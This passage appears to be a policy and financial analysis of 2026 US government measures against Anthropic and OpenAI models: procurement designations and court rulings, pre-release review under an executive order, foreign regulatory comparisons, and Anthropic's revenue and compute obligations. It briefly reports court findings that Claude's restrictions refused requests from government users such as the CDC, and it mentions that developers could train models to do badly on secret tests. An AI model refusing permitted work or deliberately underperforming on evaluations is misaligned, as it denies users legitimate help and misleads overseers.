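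Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have done far more damage than the June order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military and offer Claude to their cloud customers, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The formal designations that followed were narrower and rested on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from information technology contracts and subcontracts because "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

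Anthropic won the first case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misused section 3252 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That section does not allow the Pentagon to forbid contractors from having unrelated dealings with a supplier.

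The government's evidence was weak. Officials first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government then argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, who had written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

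Anthropic told the court that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the estimate, and nobody could check it because Lin had suspended the measures in the spring. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, so if the estimate is roughly right, most of the loss would have come from private companies.

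Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

Four weeks later Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that an argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had given similar evidence less weight. The refusals Lin examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary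 commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The difference between the statutes explains part of the split. A company that openly refuses two uses of its product does not look much like an adversary planning sabotage, but section 4713 requires only that "any person" might manipulate how the product works. The two courts directly disagree about the Constitution. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were sufficient.

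The ruling worries other suppliers, since AI companies commonly restrict how customers may use their models. CCIA, a computer industry association, objected that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

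For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects contractors' other business with Anthropic unless a higher court reverses it. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that the dispute could lead private customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, however the litigation ends (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

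### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could apply to foreign customers of an AI model without a dispute over what counts as an export. But the act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting the video app TikTok. An AI company would surely argue that text and code from a model qualify too. Like export law, the act is of little use for stopping a sale from one American to another.

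The Defense Production Act mainly lets the president compel sales, not stop them, by requiring companies to put government orders ahead of others. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin noted, that would have treated the company as essential to national security just as the Pentagon was preparing to call it a threat. The act also lets the president allocate materials and services. A government order large enough to fill a company's computers could therefore leave less capacity for ordinary customers, though this would be an indirect way to stop a sale.

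### Constitutional objections

A company could argue that a ban on selling its model violates the First Amendment because the model's answers are speech, or because customers have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled how far they will accept this argument. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

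Retaliation is a simpler claim, because the company only has to show that officials punished it for what it said. Anthropic had some evidence of this in June. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities (Rozenshtein). But the D.C. Circuit ruling makes this claim harder to win when officials can point to something the company refused to do, as they could in June with Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5.

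The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important, but officials can act first in an emergency. A challenge to the June order would therefore have depended on how urgent the danger was. Anthropic's finding that several other models could do the same things would have helped the company argue that it was less urgent.

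The same amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but this is probably the weakest objection to a temporary ban. Courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Anthropic kept its models and could sell them again within three weeks. A permanent ban on a model that had cost billions to develop would make a better case, but even then customers would struggle to win compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned its supplier's entire output. Legion, which lost the use of Fable 5 because of an order to Anthropic, would have been in much the same position.

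## Review and approval before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. The order invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release, an arrangement that is officially voluntary. Within a month, the administration had forced one company's models off sale and persuaded another company to delay a launch. Critics on the left and right soon called the result a licensing system.

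The government had already tested models under agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In May the department also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be then delayed the order for weeks.

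### The steps in Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a four-step process.

The government first builds a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capability counts, a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

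A developer can then ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. It has almost no other way to find out, because it can't run a classified test itself. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protecting the developer's secrets and intellectual property during this time.

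Finally, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that these partners can secure critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are much smaller than the technology companies and big banks that joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

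The order doesn't specify how long trusted partners have the model before the public does. The 30-day limit covers only the government's access before that stage, so the public could wait much longer. If a company handed over a finished model on 1 March, the government could keep it until the end of the month. If the partners then had it for six weeks, ordinary customers would get it in the middle of May. Anthropic expected a model like Mythos to stay ahead for 6 to 12 months. Thirty days is between a twelfth and a sixth of that time, and the partner stage would add to the delay.

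The government does not approve anything at any step. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models.

This denial limits only what officials can do under that section. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Commerce could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced into the process couldn't sue based on the denial.

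The Congressional Research Service worries that a voluntary scheme may miss dangers because major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also points out that the order provides no new money, and that a government store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would be a target for attackers.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

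OpenAI went through something like this process before officials had finished designing it. On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman had discussed the model the previous day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

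A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes Sol, the most powerful of three versions, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "critical" on its own scale of cyber risk.

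The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part, which could mean that officials just received a list. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also describes the companies as government-approved.

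The request also held back two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which customers could already buy, at half the price, so for many of them the delay postponed a price cut more than a new ability. Officials may still have had a reason to include the cheaper versions, because all three models improved strongly with more reasoning effort on ExploitGym, another test of cyber skills.

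OpenAI complied with the request but publicly objected to it. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It presented the limited preview as the fastest way to a general release.

Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. All three versions went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and about when Altman had told staff to expect it.

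Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for only a few days longer than OpenAI's release was delayed. But OpenAI's delay should have done much less damage per day, because its customers had not lost a product they were already using. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also knew roughly when its wait would end.

### Who chooses the first customers

The government's influence over partner lists seems to have grown in July. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A new government programme called Gold Eagle would take over the choice of partners. Companies would need government approval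 before including any partner in a launch, according to Quartz (2026).

The White House said that participation was voluntary. CNBC's account relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the government's earlier use of Lutnick's list of institutions for Mythos 5 and approved customers for GPT-5.6. A sign-off also goes further than the executive order, under which developers and officials collaborate to select partners.

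Control over who gets a model first matters commercially even if general release follows soon. A bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors can fix its software sooner, and a security company can build a product around it. The government also has its own interests as a customer. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

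### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. The public still doesn't know the threshold for a covered model or who the trusted partners are.

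According to leaked details, the framework would limit employees' access to the models during the 30-day review, keep the models in high-security environments and require detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The security measures may reassure a developer worried about the security of its weights, but the lack of a single office in charge makes it harder to know whose objection is holding up a launch. It is unclear whether foreign governments can become trusted partners, which matters to allies that lost or nearly lost access to Mythos in June.

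*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said that it exempts open-weight models. The practical argument for the exemption is that these models do not yet match the best American ones. The reported exemption is still odd, because nobody can recall open weights after release. Review before release therefore matters most for these models, at least once they become capable enough to be dangerous.

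The administration was still keeping the framework secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Launches from September to November 2026

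Later launches looked more ordinary. In September, Semafor reported a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra, which could reflect a government request, OpenAI's own caution or a shortage of computing power. It is hard for outsiders to tell which.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November. Organisations that wanted Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards, could apply through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). The company was therefore taking applications itself again, although officials may still have influenced the decisions.

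GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called Astra, the larger of the two versions, a new frontier model for the hardest projects. Both versions went on sale that day to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through the API (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Neither company started with a preview for about 20 approved customers, the way OpenAI had in June.

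The smooth launches are weak evidence that the government had stepped back. A review under the framework takes place before a company announces anything, and Anthropic had promised in June to give officials early access to models that matter for national security. The launches may have gone smoothly because the reviews were working as intended and finishing on time, because officials had become less worried, or because some models were never reviewed. Customers were better off in any case, because they could use each model on the day it was announced.

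### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that government review of AI models amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now determines the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. In his view, these steps amount to licensing together, though no single one does.

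Conner's argument depends on the threat behind the government's requests. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and Conner is certain that OpenAI took note. A company that saw what happened to the last one that refused may comply with a request as readily as with an order.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion earlier. Published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, it calls the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and treats the two June episodes as confirmation. This agreement across party lines makes it harder to dismiss the charge as ordinary opposition to Trump.

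The administration denies that it approves releases. When Axios reported government approval for GPT-5.6's release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", that any testing was voluntary and that the executive order bars mandatory licensing.

This is mostly right as a description of the law. No statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait, and it could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the order. But the official overstated the order's effect. The order withholds authority for licensing under only one section, and it left Commerce free to demand an export licence from Anthropic.

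The critics' description of what companies face is better supported than the White House's. When Anthropic refused the government's request to withdraw a model, it received a letter the same day threatening criminal penalties. OpenAI held back a model when the government asked, though it said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it was already cooperating with officials before the order against Anthropic. The White House's description would look much more accurate if a company openly declined a review, launched on schedule, and faced no consequences.

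In some ways the arrangement is worse for a company than a formal licence. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a written decision and appeal if it loses, whereas a developer under the framework faces a classified threshold and receives no formal decision to challenge. The government also denies that any such permission exists, which makes a refusal even harder to appeal.

Conner also worries about abuse. Under secret rules, he suggests, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, similarly warns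 that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions. Anthropic's promises in June, which included computing power for government research, suggest how this could work, though the company might have made some of them anyway.

### Do secret rules favour big companies?

On 8 September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the political left and right published a letter asking the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies, because they have seen the rules and most of their competitors have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Smaller and open-source developers generally did not take part in the August preview.

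Review before release gives large AI companies an advantage over a small company building a closed model near the frontier. OpenAI could plan a launch around the review, keep experts in Washington and arrange a call with the commerce secretary. The smaller company wouldn't know whether its model was likely to qualify or how much time to allow for the review. If it is running out of investors' money, an unexpected two-month delay could be more dangerous for it than for Anthropic, which has other models to sell in the meantime.

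The charge is weaker for open-weight developers. If the reported exemption is real, they avoid the review, while OpenAI and Anthropic face its delays. An open-weight developer could gain customers while a closed model is under review. But only anonymous sources have reported the exemption, and developers can't tell how long it will last.

The administration could solve most of this problem by publishing the parts of the framework that don't reveal the benchmark, such as the timetable, the criteria for trusted partners and the name of the office that a developer should call. Officials have a plausible reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn what the government fears most.

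### Proposals for a US law

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute specifying who may stop a model, on what evidence, for how long and with what right of appeal. At present, several officials share the first decision, the evidence is classified, the only time limit is the government's 30 days, and the order provides no appeal.

A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Outside evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that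 the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

This standard would probably have kept Fable 5 on sale in June, because the government would have had to convince a judge that a bypass that eight other models could match threatened an imminent catastrophe. A court hearing would also have given Anthropic the written evidence it said it never received. The standard's weakness is that it requires the threat to be imminent. Officials in June were worried partly about what the next bypass might reveal, and a court applying this test might have to wait until someone had found that bypass. Anthropic benefits from a high bar because it was the target of the only such order.

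Conner would let the executive branch act faster but with more checks on its power. He thinks Congress may need to give the president clear authority to restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. He wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority the government uses, so that officials can't bypass a careful new AI law by sending another letter under export law. He would also extend them to open-weight models. He cites two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

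Other proposals focus on testing. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A law could require a company to test a model but let it sell the model whatever the results. The tests would take some time and money, but the company's revenue would not depend on an official's judgement.

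### How the European Union and China do it

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers of new models began.

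The European system does not require approval before release. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. A developer can work out for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, because a model can exceed the threshold and still be poor at hacking.

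The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through API access or the source code. Before asking for a measure, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead of a withdrawal. The provider has procedural rights, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. Anthropic's talks with Commerce in June ended in a similar exchange of commitments for access, but the terms stayed secret and no court had a defined role.

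A European withdrawal would also cover a smaller market. It would stop sales only in the EU, so the company could still sell everywhere else, including to Europeans living in Chicago, without checking anyone's nationality.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most general chatbots. The James Madison Institute says the registration process has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products can output.

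The Chinese system focuses mainly on content. The 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies test their models' answers to sensitive questions before they register. These tests are a poor way to assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The rules also don't cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a Chinese developer can generally use a model internally or serve customers abroad without registering it. A developer whose launch was blocked would lose domestic consumers but not necessarily its foreign revenue.

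China's regulator publishes lists of registered services, so a business there can check whether a product has cleared the process before building on it. American customers have no such list for covered frontier models. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the statute's first provisions on AI, which cover ethics, risk monitoring and security supervision in general terms. The amendment gives the authorities a firmer legal basis for new AI rules, but it did not add another approval step before launch.

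## What revenue from model sales pays for

The gross margin on model sales helps pay for the next models and the computing capacity they will need. It has often not covered these costs, and investors have made up the difference.

### From the customer's payment to the next model

Epoch AI, a research group, used reporting by The Information to estimate how Anthropic spent its money in 2025. The company took in about $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion of it on serving customers, a gross margin of 40 per cent. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion cost of training models. Investors paid for the rest, along with about $2.9 billion of other costs.

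Those figures are based on projections from December 2025, but the revenue projection was close. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts Anthropic's audited revenue for the year at $4.6 billion. The roughly $10 billion that The Next Web reported for 2025 was probably a run rate, since Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives a run rate of $9 billion at the end of that year.

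By the third quarter of 2026, sales covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs. Revenue from July to September was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, and salaries and other running costs took about 33 cents. Another 12 cents was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Together these costs came to about $1.03 per dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $567 million before interest and financing charges.

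The 58 cents includes computing for purposes other than serving customers, so, as Sacra warns, it can't be used to calculate gross margin. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated the second-quarter margin at about 44 per cent. That now looks too low, because it implies about $6.5 billion in direct costs, and Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing that quarter. Unless the company had large direct costs besides computing, its gross margin was above 50 per cent in the second quarter and above 40 per cent in the third.

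Anthropic also reported a much bigger net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment (the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). Anthropic had borrowed from investors under agreements that convert the debt into shares. As the company's valuation rose, those shares became worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. The net loss is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's business, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months.

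OpenAI has relied much more on investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year, about half of it with Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around minus 122 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

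| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | −$0.35 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | +$0.08 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | −$0.03 |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.1 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion | −$1.60 |
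| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | About $5.7 billion | Loss of about $7 billion | −$1.22 |

The two companies may define their costs differently, and OpenAI's quarterly figures are unaudited. But the gap in the first quarter of 2026 is so wide that different definitions alone probably don't explain it.

### The bill for future computing

Anthropic has to buy computing power before it knows how much it will sell. It typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs for the next year or so are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them even if the seats are empty.

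A small change in growth can therefore turn a profit into a loss. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent and its computing costs by 64 per cent. It made its first operating profit that quarter. In the third quarter, revenue rose by only 47 per cent and computing costs by 77 per cent, and the profit disappeared. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, as well as the donation charge.

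Anthropic is now signing much longer contracts. In November 2026 it disclosed about $895.4 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

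About $213.8 billion of these commitments is in arrangements that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Other contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the computers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of the value of seven large contracts, worth $630 billion in the October version of the prospectus, was non-cancellable.

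Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending. At the end of September they had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet provided, equal to about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter pace. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of revenue came from usage-based charges, which stop when the customer stops using the model.

### Why sales matter to a company with $147 billion

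Anthropic could easily survive a short ban. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, before any proceeds from an IPO (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of the money came from investors. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

If Anthropic had sold nothing for a year from October 2026, it would have owed $69.8 billion under its commitments and perhaps $23 billion for salaries and other running costs, if these stayed at their third-quarter level. Even without an IPO, it would have ended the year with about $54 billion. But $14.8 billion of that is a credit line, which banks might not want to extend to a company with no sales.

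The years after that would be much harder. Anthropic has committed to pay about $378 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year. At the third-quarter pace, its sales bring in only $68 billion a year. Even if all the arrangements it can leave fell in this period and it left them all, it would still owe about $50 billion a year for computing alone. The plan works only if sales grow a lot or investors put in much more money.

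Investors are more likely to fund an AI developer if its sales are growing. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, about five to seven times the third-quarter pace. A restriction that made this growth look doubtful would make the next round of funding more expensive, even if the lost sales were small.

One financing vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, probably because the lenders didn't want to depend on Anthropic's lease payments alone.

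A ban on sales may not delay the next model. Anthropic would be paying for most of its computers anyway, so it could use the idle ones for research and training, and might finish the next model sooner. The ban would cause problems later, when Anthropic had to sign contracts for the model after that. Investors would also have less reason to pay for training if they expected the government to keep the result off the market.

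### Estimating the direct loss

A simple formula gives the revenue a seller loses when a government restricts one of its models:

**Direct loss = monthly revenue × months × share of revenue from the restricted model × share of that spending not moved to the seller's other models**

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter comes to about $5.67 billion a month. Suppose a restriction lasts three months, the restricted model brings in 30 per cent of revenue, and customers move only half of that spending to Anthropic's other models. Anthropic would then lose $5.67 billion × 3 × 0.30 × 0.50, or about $2.6 billion. The 30 per cent and the 50 per cent are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

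| Assumed share of revenue from the restricted model | Assumed share of that spending not moved | Loss over three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $0.9 billion |
| 30% | 50% | $2.6 billion |
| 30% | 90% | $4.6 billion |
| 60% | 50% | $5.1 billion |
| 100% (every model the company sells) | 100% | $17.0 billion |

A seller can lose half of its customers' spending even if they stay, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when customers switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which was half the price. Anthropic would have lost more if many customers had also gone to competitors.

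The formula gives a much smaller number for the June order. Anthropic's revenue was then about $3.9 billion a month, and the models were unavailable for 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so its share of revenue is a guess. If it would have brought in 10 per cent and Anthropic lost half of that, the order cost the company about $115 million, or 1 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

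Anthropic's results are consistent with a small loss from the order. Before the order, the company had reportedly told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter, according to Smalera. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million, even though the order covered most of the last three weeks of the quarter. The order could still have caused a loss of this size, because demand for Anthropic's other models was growing fast enough to hide it.

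The evidence is slightly better on the effect of a rule that limits who may buy. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a government forced Anthropic to shut out all of these customers for three months, they couldn't move to another of its models, so the last term in the formula would be 100 per cent. Anthropic would lose about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. It might lose some of that revenue even without such a rule, since it has its own reasons to enforce its terms.

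Profit usually falls by less than revenue, because the seller no longer has to pay to serve the customers it has lost. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, which is another assumption, a $2.6 billion loss of revenue would reduce Anthropic's profit by $1.3 billion if it could avoid all the costs of serving those customers. If it could avoid none of them, profit would fall by the full $2.6 billion. That would exceed its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which was $2.5 billion before share-based pay and the donation charge.

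In the short run the true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because most of the computing is already under contract. Anthropic could save some money by dropping its expensive short-term computing, but it plans to replace that with its own dedicated infrastructure, including $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom. The switch should lower its costs in normal times but leave it with less to cut during a ban.

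### If growth stops

The formula assumes that monthly revenue would have stayed the same without the restriction. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the formula could leave out most of the loss.

Suppose a restriction held Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion a quarter for two quarters, when it would otherwise have kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter. Without the restriction, Anthropic's revenue would have been $25.0 billion in the first quarter and $36.7 billion in the second, or $61.7 billion in total. With the restriction, it is $34 billion, about $28 billion less. That loss is more than ten times the loss in the three-month example, although the restriction lasts only twice as long.

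This example gives an upper estimate of the effect of restricting one model. Removing a single product would not stop all growth, because customers could still increase their use of Anthropic's other models and the company could release new ones. The growth also depends on Anthropic having enough computing power to serve more than twice as much demand within six months, which might not be available.

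Revenue growth was already slowing, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on customers' dislike of several Opus models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, and stronger competition from OpenAI. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 23 per cent. If revenue grew by 23 per cent a quarter instead of 47, a two-quarter freeze would cost about $13 billion.

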